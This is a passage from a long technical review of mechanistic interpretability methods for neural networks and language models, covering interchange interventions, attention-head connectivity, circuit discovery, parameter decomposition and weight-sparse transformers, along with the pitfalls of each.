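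The paper's appendix reports several controls. For each of the ten motion and colour networks, the team generated 100 random maps with the same stretching factors as the learned one. The random maps had an average index of 0.0009, compared with 0.261 for the learned maps. Random maps are easy to beat because they are not optimized, so the team also trained new maps after shuffling the correct answers. These averaged 0.010. In Swin-Base, shuffling the content and style labels brought the ratios close to 1. The method also did not separate an image's content from the category of the digit it showed, which is the correct result because the content determines the category.

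Optimization therefore can't produce these results from arbitrary labels. But true labels, unlike shuffled ones, could be related to the network's activity even without training, because an untrained network also passes on information about its input. None of these controls includes a comparison with an untrained network, which is how Lepori and colleagues identified misleading weight masks.

The restriction to linear maps is also important. Much of the evidence on this point comes from interchange interventions, which copy part of a network's activity from one input to another and check whether the answer changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that unrestricted nonlinear maps can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational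 Explanation* (2025), these assumptions are roughly that the network solves the task, is large enough to hold the algorithm, and has layers that are close to one-to-one. In experiments, Sutter and colleagues even achieved perfect scores with language models that had random weights, because the map was powerful enough to perform the computation itself.

A linear map can fit its training examples without generalizing to new ones. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search in two versions of a language model for the subspace that holds the carried digit in column addition. Each learned subspace had more than 2,000 dimensions, about half of the total. Yet swapping the activations in that subspace between new problems changed the answer as intended only 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other.

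### Directions that work for the wrong reason

Passing a test on new examples doesn't settle the matter either. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with one input x, three hidden neurons and one output:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output equals x, and the signal travels through h₃. The output does not depend on h₁, and h₂ is normally zero. Yet an experimenter can control the output through the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which does not involve h₃. If x = 1 and the experimenter copies in the activity along this direction from a run with x = 5, the hidden activity changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. This happens because the intervention transfers part of the difference in h₁ to h₂, which affects the output when it is not zero.

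Ablation has the same weakness. Removing this direction from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output is −1 + 1 = 0, the same as if h₃ had been silenced. The selective losses in the recurrent networks could in principle arise this way, and shuffling the answers wouldn't rule it out, because the relation between h₁ and the input is real.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. In a typical example, the model reads that Mary and John visited a shop and that John then handed some milk to someone, and it has to supply the name "Mary". To find a direction that represents the order of the names, the team used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the subspace to copy in an interchange intervention. They searched among the 3,072 neurons of one layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.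 The table shows how much copying reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

| What the team copied | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that relevant later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activity | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part of the activity that later components cannot read, and copying the whole MLP activity had no such effect. The residual direction passed both checks. The test sentences already used new names, objects and templates, so testing on new examples alone would not have exposed the problem.

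Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as facts about distributed representations. They count the MLP intervention as a failure to find anything because it changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several components share this signal, so a consistent shift from one of them matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

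Wu and colleagues also argue that the test would reject h₃, the faithful direction in the three-neuron example. They keep only the part of h₃'s direction that affects the output, and copying along it from x = 5 to x = 1 then gives 1.8 instead of 5. But this result depends on leaving that part shorter than unit length. Rescaling it to unit length, as copying along a direction normally requires, makes the output 5 again. The misleading direction then also gives 5, because only one direction can affect a single output and every candidate reduces to it. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP writes to 768 dimensions.

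In the residual stream, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole activity. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Suppose changing the input moves the activity by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Copying the whole activity raises the output by 1. Copying only along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises it by about 1.21, because this also moves the second coordinate, which the input never changed. Training that rewards a larger effect favours such directions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that it aimed for the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend comparing the effect of every learned direction with the effect of copying the whole activity, which requires no training.

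Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often such interventions mislead by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers stayed the same. Liu and Chen then trained DAS to change whether a model continued with "he" or "she". For the three kinds of pathway that push individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on the hidden pathways. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, where the natural signal was strong, the figure was at most about 7%, though it was higher in the larger models.

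In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions, including DAS, depended on later neurons being outside their normal range. The same check detected 80 to 94% of the planted cases it was designed to detect, but at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination of activities was unusual. These experiments swap activity instead of removing it, but an investigator could apply the same check to the recurrent networks by comparing later activity after each ablation with activity on ordinary trials.

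## Attention heads in language models: wiring compared with activity

Directions also matter for the wiring of a language model, because the components of a transformer all write to and read from the same set of numbers instead of having separate connections to one another. How strongly one component can affect another depends on the directions in which the first writes and the second reads.

### One channel for every layer

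A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream (768 numbers in GPT-2 Small). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers pass information to each other through it.

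An attention head moves information from one token's stream to another's. Its query and key weights determine which tokens it draws on, and its value and output weights determine what it copies from them. In GPT-2 Small, each set of weights uses only 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so two heads could in principle have no dimensions in common.

Suppose the residual stream had two numbers per token and head A always wrote along the direction (1, 0). A later head that reads along (0.6, 0.8) would pick up 60% of A's signal, and one that reads along (0, 1) would pick up none. Two heads are unconnected only if the write and read directions are at an exact right angle, which training is unlikely to produce.

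Information also stays in the stream until a later component removes it, so a head in the first layer can affect the last layer directly. Elhage and colleagues describe such links as "virtual weights", calculated by multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of another. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, which make 10,296 pairs of heads. All of these pairs could have such a link except the 792 within the same layer. In the fully connected image classifiers, a neuron had connections only to the neighbouring layers, and pruning removed most of those. Attention heads have almost no missing links, so a search for communities among them has to rely on differences in link strength.

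### Structural and functional connectivity

In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues compare this wiring with what the heads do as a model reads text. They borrow their methods from neuroscientists, who compare the nerve fibres between brain regions with correlations in the regions' activity, but they don't claim that transformers work like brains.

Structural connectivity measures how strongly one head writes into directions that a later head reads. Let O be the matrix that turns what a head reads into what it writes, and S the matrix it uses to score pairs of tokens when deciding where to attend. The structural connectivity from head A to head B is

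SC(A→B) = ‖O_A S_B‖ + ‖O_A S_Bᵀ‖ + ‖O_A O_B‖

The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The three terms are A's possible influence on B's queries, keys and values. Because O and S are each products of two sets of weights, they stay the same if someone changes a head's query weights and compensates in its key weights, which avoids one of the artefacts from the second section. But the score does depend on the size of the weights, because Li and colleagues, unlike Elhage and colleagues, do not divide each term by the sizes of its two matrices. A head with large weights will therefore tend to have strong connections to many others.

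Functional connectivity is the correlation between two heads' activity over a body of text. A head's activity at a token is the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream there. In the main version, the team first removes the part of each head's activity that the length of the residual stream predicts, because heads that read the same stream may have correlated activity without affecting one another.

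The coupling κ is the correlation between structural and functional connectivity across all pairs of heads from different layers. If the most strongly wired pairs were also the most correlated, κ would be close to 1.

### How well does wiring predict activity?

Over whole models, κ was +0.075 for Llama-3.1-8B, −0.03 for GPT-2 Small and 0.00 for Pythia-160M. Even in Llama, structural connectivity accounts for only about 0.6% of the variation in functional connectivity (0.075²).

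The team also calculated κ separately for the early, middle and late thirds of each model. In Llama, it fell from 0.173 to 0.104 to 0.011. Pythia-160M had the highest value, 0.40 in its early layers, but −0.07 in its late ones. GPT-2 Small has the same number of layers and heads as Pythia-160M, yet its κ was 0.20 in both the middle and late thirds. Wiring can therefore be a good guide to activity at a certain depth in one model but not at the same depth in another, even when both have the same number of layers and heads.

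A model's κ can be about zero overall but positive within its parts because most pairs of heads span different parts. If κ for each third is calculated only from the pairs inside it, the three thirds of GPT-2 Small cover 2,592 of the 9,504 pairs, or 27%. Differences between depths can also hide a relationship, for example if later layers have stronger wiring but less correlated activity.

The wiring could matter even if κ is low. One head might control where another attends without changing the length of the vector the second head writes. The first would then determine what the second copies, but their activities need not be correlated. A few extremely strong connections could also dominate κ, and a rank correlation would be less sensitive to them.

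Conversely, heads can have correlated activity without any link between them. In Llama-3.1-8B, groups of four heads share key and value weights. Within a layer, the average correlation strength was 0.36 for heads in the same group and 0.18 for heads in different groups. Heads in the same layer cannot send each other signals, so this similarity must come from their inputs and shared weights.

### A circuit for finding the right name

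To see whether communities correspond to anything known, Li and colleagues used a circuit that other researchers had already traced in GPT-2 Small. The circuit handles the task from the previous section, in which the model has to supply the indirect object, "Mary", after text that mentions Mary once and John twice. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found 26 heads with seven roles in this task:

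| Role | What the heads do |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | Detect that "John" has appeared before |
| Induction heads | Detect the same repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | Steer the name movers away from "John", the subject |
| Name movers | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
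| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Take over if the name movers are missing |

The team established these roles by intervening on the model, working backwards from the output. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's signal, along a chosen path, with its signal from a version of the sentence that had three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell sharply, that path mattered. When they replaced the output of every head except the 26 with an average, the model kept 87% of its preference for the right name.

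The circuit is still an imperfect standard to check against. When the team disabled all the name movers, the preference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. The team also left the MLP neurons intact, and the model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

### Activity communities partly match the roles

Li and colleagues used the Louvain algorithm to group GPT-2 Small's heads by the positive correlations in their activity over 100,000 tokens of general text. They compared the resulting communities with the seven roles using two measures. Normalized mutual information (NMI) measures how much a head's community reveals about its role, from 0 for nothing to 1 for a perfect match. Purity is the share of the 26 heads that belong to the main community for their role.

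| Measure | Trained model | Model with random weights | Trained model, roles shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMI | 0.37–0.41 | 0.05 | about 0.17 |
| Purity | 0.81–0.85 | 0.70 | about 0.66 |

The last column is the fairest baseline because it keeps the trained model's communities and changes only which head has which role. Against that baseline, the match is better than chance but modest. A purity of 0.81 to 0.85 means 21 or 22 of the 26 heads were in the main community for their role, compared with about 17 by chance. High purity alone doesn't show a good match, since putting every head in one community would give a perfect purity score and an NMI of 0.

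Depth might explain part of the match. Heads with the same role tend to be in nearby layers. For example, the S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, and the name movers in layers 9 and 10. Activity is also strongly correlated within layers, so communities that followed the layers would partly match the roles. Shuffling roles only among heads at similar depths would test for this.

The result also goes against one hope from the first section, that a circuit might stay inside one community. NMI can be above zero only if the 26 heads belong to at least two communities, so someone who studied a single community would miss part of the circuit.

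Most importantly, these communities were identified from activity, so their match with roles is not evidence that communities in the weights also correspond to roles. Because κ is close to zero for GPT-2 Small as a whole, there is little reason to expect the two kinds of community to be the same.

Li and colleagues present their method as a way to generate hypotheses for later causal tests. They acknowledge that structural connectivity measures possible communication and that functional connectivity is only correlational. The method leaves out the MLPs, and it has so far recovered known structure but found no new circuits. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, by Deng and Jin, also reports modular communities and a dissociation between structure and function, in networks of learned features from Gemma 3.

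### Heads that are active together but do no joint work

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) shows why such hypotheses need testing. Xu marked each head as focused or unfocused for each example, depending on the largest share of attention it gave to any one token. Xu then clustered heads that tended to be focused in the same examples, disabled a cluster, and compared the damage with that from disabling random sets of heads.

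In two ordinary models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, disabling the clusters impaired the model more than disabling random heads. On a copying task, disabling a cluster of five heads in OLMo's first layer raised the model's error by 1.85, compared with an average of 0.60 for five random heads from that layer. But the intact model was right only 1% of the time on this task, so it had little ability to lose. Xu also used known head types to choose the number of clusters and which cluster to test, so the procedure was not entirely blind.

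The third model, OLMoE, is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Xu clustered OLMoE's heads separately for inputs that took similar routes. These clusters matched known head types about three standard deviations better than clusters from random groupings of the inputs. Yet disabling the chosen cluster improved the model's predictions. Xu points out that heads can be active together because something else drives them all, even if they contribute little, or because they add a similar bias that the rest of the network has to cancel.

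### A community found from weights alone

Richard Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, tested communities that came from the weights. Golechha and colleagues had trained GPT-2's clusters apart, whereas he looked for communities that ordinary training had left in GPT-2 Small. His measure of the link between a writer with matrix W and a reader with matrix R corrects for the size of their weights:

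C = ‖RW‖/(‖R‖ ‖W‖)

So many links are stronger than chance that it is difficult to decide which ones to count. Averaged over queries, keys and values, 47% of the links between heads were at least two standard deviations above what random directions would give. Wang therefore compared each link with others of the same type that spanned the same number of layers, which left 1,051 of 28,512 possible links, or about 4%.

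Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compared this kind of score with one based only on which directions the heads use, not how strongly they use them. Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small, the two measures had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89, but among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations were between −0.25 and 0.19. Some of that drop is a side effect of the selection, because a pair that qualifies on one measure can have a low score on the other. Still, a graph that keeps only the strongest links could look quite different depending on the measure.

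Wang's links formed five communities, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the induction heads he had identified by their behaviour. These heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. To test the community, he gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The first half is unpredictable, so any improvement in the second half must come from copying. He then replaced each head's contribution with its average:

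| Heads disabled | Share of the copying ability lost |
|---|---|
| The 30-head community | 94.7% |
| Random sets with as many heads in each layer (median) | 1.9% |
| The five induction heads only | 60.8% |

This is much stronger evidence for weight communities than a match with activity. A group of heads found from the weights alone proved necessary for an identifiable ability, and Wang got the same result in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

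It is less clear that the community is a functional module for copying. Wang concludes that its other 25 heads contain redundant copying machinery, since disabling them along with the induction heads does more damage than disabling the induction heads alone. But a random set will rarely include all five induction heads, so the random sets don't show how much more damage disabling any 25 other heads would do once those five are disabled. Disabling the induction heads together with 25 random heads would be a better comparison.

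The community also contains two of the three name movers from the indirect-object circuit, so it probably does more than copy repeated tokens. The circuit again crosses a community boundary. Wang tested only this community, because he already knew what its induction heads did, so he did not show a double dissociation.

### Communities and cognitive skills

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) worked at a larger scale in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, asking whether communities correspond to broad skills such as planning or reading. They studied Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna, three related models with about seven billion parameters each. They use "module" to mean a whole weight matrix, such as the query weights of one layer.

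They linked these matrices using 174 sets of multiple-choice questions. ChatGPT labelled each question with the skills it required, from a list of 53. They then pruned the model separately for each set and recorded what share of each matrix survived, giving less weight to cases where pruning changed the model's accuracy a lot. They combined these shares with the skill labels to estimate how important each matrix was for each skill. Two matrices have a strong link if they are important for the same skills, whether or not one sends signals to the other, so the communities found from these links are not structural either.

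The communities had significantly different mixtures of skills, which is unsurprising because the team used skills to form the links. When the team grouped the skills by the matrices each relied on, the groups did not match standard categories such as memory, language and social cognition. Agreement ranged from about −0.05 to 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. This may be partly because the list of skills came from research on people and includes memory for sounds, which a model that only reads text has no obvious use for.

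Bhandari and colleagues also tested whether the communities were useful for fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a particular task. They chose questions that required skills matching a community and trained only the matrices in that community. This changed the weights more than training random matrices did, but it did not make the model significantly more accurate. Training all the matrices gave the best results.

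The random matrices were a demanding comparison because, for each matrix in the community, the team picked one of the same type only one or two layers away, which could easily have a similar function. They also used a validation set of just 100 questions. If the accuracies come from that set, the accuracy of a model that gets half the questions right has a standard error of five percentage points, so the test could have missed a small advantage. Even if a community carries out a skill, other parts of the model may be able to learn the same improvement. Ablating the community would test more directly whether it carries out the skill.

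## What must be shown before a cluster explains anything

A cluster can be a good place to start looking without explaining anything. Suppose an interpreter finds a cluster in the front-door network, which reports a house number and the colour of the paint, and concludes that the cluster explains how the network reads the number. That conclusion rests on five claims, and each needs its own test:

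| Claim | A test | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The part consists of the right units | Check whether directions or pieces of the weights separate the tasks better than neurons do | The function uses a direction that crosses many neurons, including some outside the cluster |
| The part has a selective causal effect | Look for a double dissociation, and compare with random groups of the same size | A backup takes over, or the damage affects everything |
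| Its interface is narrow, and an interpreter can describe it | Swap signals that should be equivalent and see whether the output changes | A few weak connections carry an extra message |
| An interpreter can state what it computes | Predict the network's answers, including its mistakes, on new kinds of input | The description fits only the examples that suggested it |
| The parts together account for the behaviour | Run the described parts alone, then with the other parts in many different states | The parts give the right answer only when everything else is off |

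Even a few connections can carry more information than a task needs, as in Béna and Goodman's subnetworks, so an interpreter has to identify what information they carry, not just count them. If the cluster sends out only the house number, swapping its outgoing signals between two photographs of number 7, one with a red door and one with a blue door, should not change the network's answers. If the network then gets a door's colour wrong, the signals also carried information about colour.

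Saying that a cluster "reads digits" names its computation without describing it. Saying that it detects closed loops is more useful because that gives us predictions to test. A network that relied on loops might mistake a 4 with a closed top for a 9, and an interpreter can test this by drawing such 4s. If the mistakes don't appear, the description is probably wrong, even if the cluster passes every ablation test.

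Not every purpose requires all five claims. Someone who wants to delete an ability may only need to know which weights to remove and which other abilities will get worse. But anyone who wants to explain how the network recognizes a 7, or predict when it will misread one, needs to know what the part computes.

### Why ablation is not enough

In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understood completely. Their paper, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, describes a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, running three video games. They removed the chip's transistors one at a time and found some that only one game needed. Each of these transistors does something much more basic, such as part of an addition, that only one of the games happens to depend on, so calling one a "Donkey Kong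 transistor" would be misleading.

Even double dissociations have this problem. If one transistor is essential only to the first game and another only to the second, that is a perfect double dissociation, yet the chip has no module for either game. Inferring a module for each game is easy to recognize as a mistake here because engineers have the chip's circuit diagram, but nobody has such a diagram for a trained network.

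Ablation can also miss parts that matter, because networks sometimes compensate for the loss, as GPT-2 Small did when its backup name movers took over. Removing two parts together can also hide their effects if they cancel each other out, as Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Suppose a network computes 5 + 3 − 3, where one part adds 3 and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the answer at 5, so neither seems to matter, but removing only one changes the answer to 2 or 8.

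The result of an ablation depends on what else the experimenter removes at the same time. Experimenters cannot test every combination, since even 100 parts have about 10³⁰ of them, but they can test many and choose the parts so that they pass those tests.

### Splitting up the weights instead of the neurons

Parameter decomposition treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and looks for several lists, called components, that add up to it. Neither a neuron nor a single weight has to belong to just one component. A weight of 5, for example, could be 3 from one component plus 2 from another.

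Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It trains the components to meet three conditions:

- Together, they add up to the original weights.
- For any given input, a few of them are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- Each is as simple as possible, which means that it involves few layers and few directions within each layer.

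For the second condition, APD estimates how much each component contributes to the output, keeps the k components with the highest estimates, and trains them to reproduce the original network's output without the rest.

The team tested APD on a small network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which squeezes five features into two hidden neurons and then tries to recover them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

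W has five columns, one for each feature. If only the third feature is present, at strength 1, then Wx is the third column, and the other four don't affect the hidden neurons. The five columns are therefore the natural parts of this network. Grouping the two hidden neurons could not produce five parts, but APD found all five. On average, the columns it recovered pointed in almost exactly the right direction (a cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 is perfect) but were about 11% too short.

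APD is impractical for large networks because every component has as many weights as the network. Splitting a network of 67 million weights into 10,000 components would require 670 billion numbers. The results also depend heavily on k, which an investigator would rarely know in advance.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed both problems. Its method, SPD, divides each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each of which responds to activity along one direction and produces output along another. Describing one piece of a 768 × 3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. Investigators can later combine pieces that work together.

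SPD also replaces the fixed k with a small trained function that estimates, for each input, how much each piece matters. The estimate g runs from 0 (irrelevant) to 1 (essential). During training, the method multiplies every piece by a random number between g and 1, so an essential piece stays as it is while an irrelevant one can end up at any strength. The loss is

L = L_sum + β₁L_random + β₂L_layer + β₃ Σ gᵖ

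The first term makes the pieces add up to the original weights. The next two penalize any change in the output when the random numbers apply to all layers at once or to one layer at a time. The last term pushes every g towards zero, so a piece counts as important only if the network needs it. The constants β₁, β₂ and β₃ set the balance between the terms, and p is a positive power.

Irrelevant components are left partly on because switching them all off would let a useless decomposition pass the test. Someone could invent a separate component for every training example, each designed only to give the network's answer to that example, and add one more so that the components add up to the original network. Every example would then need just one component, but the decomposition would be a list of answers and would reveal nothing about the network. This decomposition fails if the other components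 can come back on at random, because they would interfere with the answer.

On the five-feature network, SPD recovered the columns' directions almost perfectly and their lengths to within 1%. SPD and APD disagreed about another toy network, which computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. Both split the weights leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one for each function. For the weights leading out, APD again found 100 parts, but SPD found what looks like a single part that every function uses. The SPD team thinks APD was wrong because of a poor choice of k, and they give good reasons, including SPD's closer match to the original network. But they also say they were unsure beforehand which answer to expect. If the right parts are debatable in a network of 50 neurons with a known task, checking a decomposition of a language model will be much harder.

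### Six pieces that give the right answer

In the largest test so far, Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered for any one token. They added an adversary, an optimizer that searches for the combination of supposedly irrelevant pieces whose removal does the most damage.

Many of these pieces span several of the model's visible components. For example, one piece of the query weights and one piece of the key weights together make several heads attend to recent tokens. When the team removed query pieces one at a time, only removing this one greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Sorting whole heads into communities could not have isolated this function.

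The study also has an example of parts that seem to explain a behaviour but don't. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The team looked for a small set of pieces that could make this prediction on its own and found six, in two understandable pathways. One carries the information that the princess is female to the next word, and the other responds to the verb "lost". With only these six pieces on, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. They also worked for "The lady lost".

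Many circuit studies would stop there. But when the adversary could restore other pieces at any strength, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six pieces can produce "her", but they can't stop the rest of the model from predicting other words. A set chosen to withstand the adversary had 150 pieces, and the team does not claim to understand all of them.

A second example shows how testing only the selected parts of a model can mislead. The model has to close an angle bracket after "< u , v", and the complete model gives the right symbol a probability of 0.547. Removing the pieces that write the output of the second attention layer (which the team numbers 1) cut that probability to 0.015. But when the team ran only the pieces they had selected for this task and removed the same ones, the probability stayed at about 1, which would make the layer seem unnecessary.

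The whole decomposition holds up moderately well against 20 steps of the adversary's search but fails against 320. Bushnaq and colleagues would like it to be more robust, but they don't think perfect robustness is the right goal, because an adversary can add up tiny, normally harmless effects from many unused parts. They suggest testing whether the decomposition withstands the ablations people are likely to perform in practice. That seems reasonable, though it means the standard for "accounts for the behaviour" depends partly on what the explanation is for.

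The decomposition is also only approximate. When the model runs with only the pieces marked as relevant, its prediction error rises from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training compute. The team's diagrams show how strongly one piece influences another, but not what function connects them. The researchers write that they have "not yet explained the network's computational graph".

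The team tested whether they understood one piece of the network well enough to change it. The piece is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)", and they altered the direction in which it writes so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, which is evidence that they were right about what the piece does, although they had deliberately picked an easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects.

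### Training a model with very few connections

Another way to get understandable parts is to train a network that has them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, gradually lowering the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

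They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it to a fixed standard with every other component held at its average activity. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall prediction error. Removing a circuit and leaving everything else in place made the model much worse at the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

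One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to follow from beginning to end:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to decide where to look, so it attends to the opening mark.
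3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from there to the current position.
4. A positive signal makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative signal a single one.

This comes much closer to an explanation than a cluster does, and it includes a measurement of the interface. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. These components may use the other 32 for other things. Indeed, when the team looked at ordinary code instead of the task examples, only some of the circuit's nodes kept a single meaning.

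A circuit for lists is the better test of prediction. The model must close a list with one square bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. According to the team's analysis, one attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

An average is a poor way to count open brackets because it also depends on the number of tokens. If each open bracket adds 1 and other tokens add 0, two open brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10 tokens. The circuit should therefore fail on long nested lists, and the complete model failed on them too. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. An ablation could have shown that these heads matter for closing lists, but not that they would fail on longer ones.

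Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending roughly a day on each. Making the weights sparser also makes a model of a given size worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits understandable. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

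Researchers have begun training sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. Early results are promising, but an explanation of the sparse model explains the ordinary one only to the extent that both compute their answers in the same way.

### Can a single weight have a meaning?

Circuit analysis starts from a chosen task, and a weight with one role in that task may have others elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead asked when a single weight matters across all the text a model was trained on. They removed one weight, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A rule might be "inside quoted speech".

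To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. This had to undo at least 75% of the damage from removing it, and restoring the weight everywhere else had to undo no more than 25%. Suppose removing a weight raises the error by 0.010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves the error 0.002 too high, that undoes 80% of the damage. If restoring it everywhere else leaves the error 0.009 too high, that undoes 10%, so the rule passes. A rule also fails if it covers more than half the text, because it is then too broad to be informative.

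| Model | Weights with a rule that works on the text that suggested it | Weights with a rule that works reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only non-zero weights. The two story models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture, and the sparse one has about six times the share of reliable rules. For Pythia, 12% of weights seemed to have a meaning at first, but almost none of those rules held on new text.

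Even in the sparse models, most weights have no reliable rule, although the share that have one rises to about a quarter among the weights with the largest effects. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes, so it does not yet describe the computation.

### Can the pattern of connections explain anything by itself?

So far we have assumed that explaining a network means finding its working parts and saying what they do. Some philosophers think this is too narrow. In *Decoupling Topological Explanations from Mechanisms*, Kostic and Khalifa argue that a pattern of connections can explain a fact about a system if the fact would have been different had the pattern been different. For example, the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* has tightly connected neighbourhoods joined by a few long shortcuts. If its connections had been completely regular or completely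 random, information would have spread less efficiently.

That example also has a mechanism, because the connections are real synapses between neurons. The mechanism is less clear in Kostic and Khalifa's main case, where some regions of the macaque cortex have correlated activity even though no nerve fibres connect them directly. Adachi and colleagues simulated thousands of networks and found that the strength of this effect depended on how often connected groups of three regions occurred across the whole network. Matching the real brain's modularity accounted for the effect much less well. Kostic and Khalifa argue that this can't be an ordinary mechanistic explanation, because the count includes groups with no causal connection to the two correlated regions.

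Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, argues that if every part of a large network depends on many others, there may be no useful way to divide it into parts, and facts about the whole could be the best explanation available. This is a fair challenge to anyone searching for modules, because the clusters in ordinary trained networks are heavily interconnected.

Rabiza's simplest example is a network that has to separate points near the middle of a line from points towards both ends. With one hidden neuron it must fail, however long it trains, but two are enough. The output of a neuron with an S-shaped activation function can only rise or only fall along the line, so no cut-off can put the middle on one side and both ends on the other. This explanation is convincing and doesn't require looking at any weights, but it depends on the activation function as well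 as the connections. If the neuron squared its input instead, the ends would give high values and the middle low ones, and one neuron would be enough.

Most of the evidence from larger networks is weaker. Researchers have found that networks with a greater variety of path lengths tend to classify digits more accurately, but this correlation doesn't show that changing the paths would change the accuracy. Rabiza accepts this and calls many such cases "candidate explanations". In one of the better-supported cases, Gabrielsson and Carlsson fixed a network's first-layer filters to form a simple loop of rotated edge detectors. The network then did better on an unfamiliar set of digits than networks with random or freely learned filters.

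The philosopher Carl Craver has a more basic objection to maps of correlated brain activity. He thinks they are like a falling barometer, which is evidence of a coming storm but doesn't explain it. The maps' nodes may not be working parts, and their edges are only correlations. In one reply they offer, Kostic and Khalifa concede the point and require the nodes and edges of an explanatory network to stand for real parts and real interactions. By that standard, communities of attention heads with correlated activity would be evidence of how a language model is organized, but would not explain what the model does.

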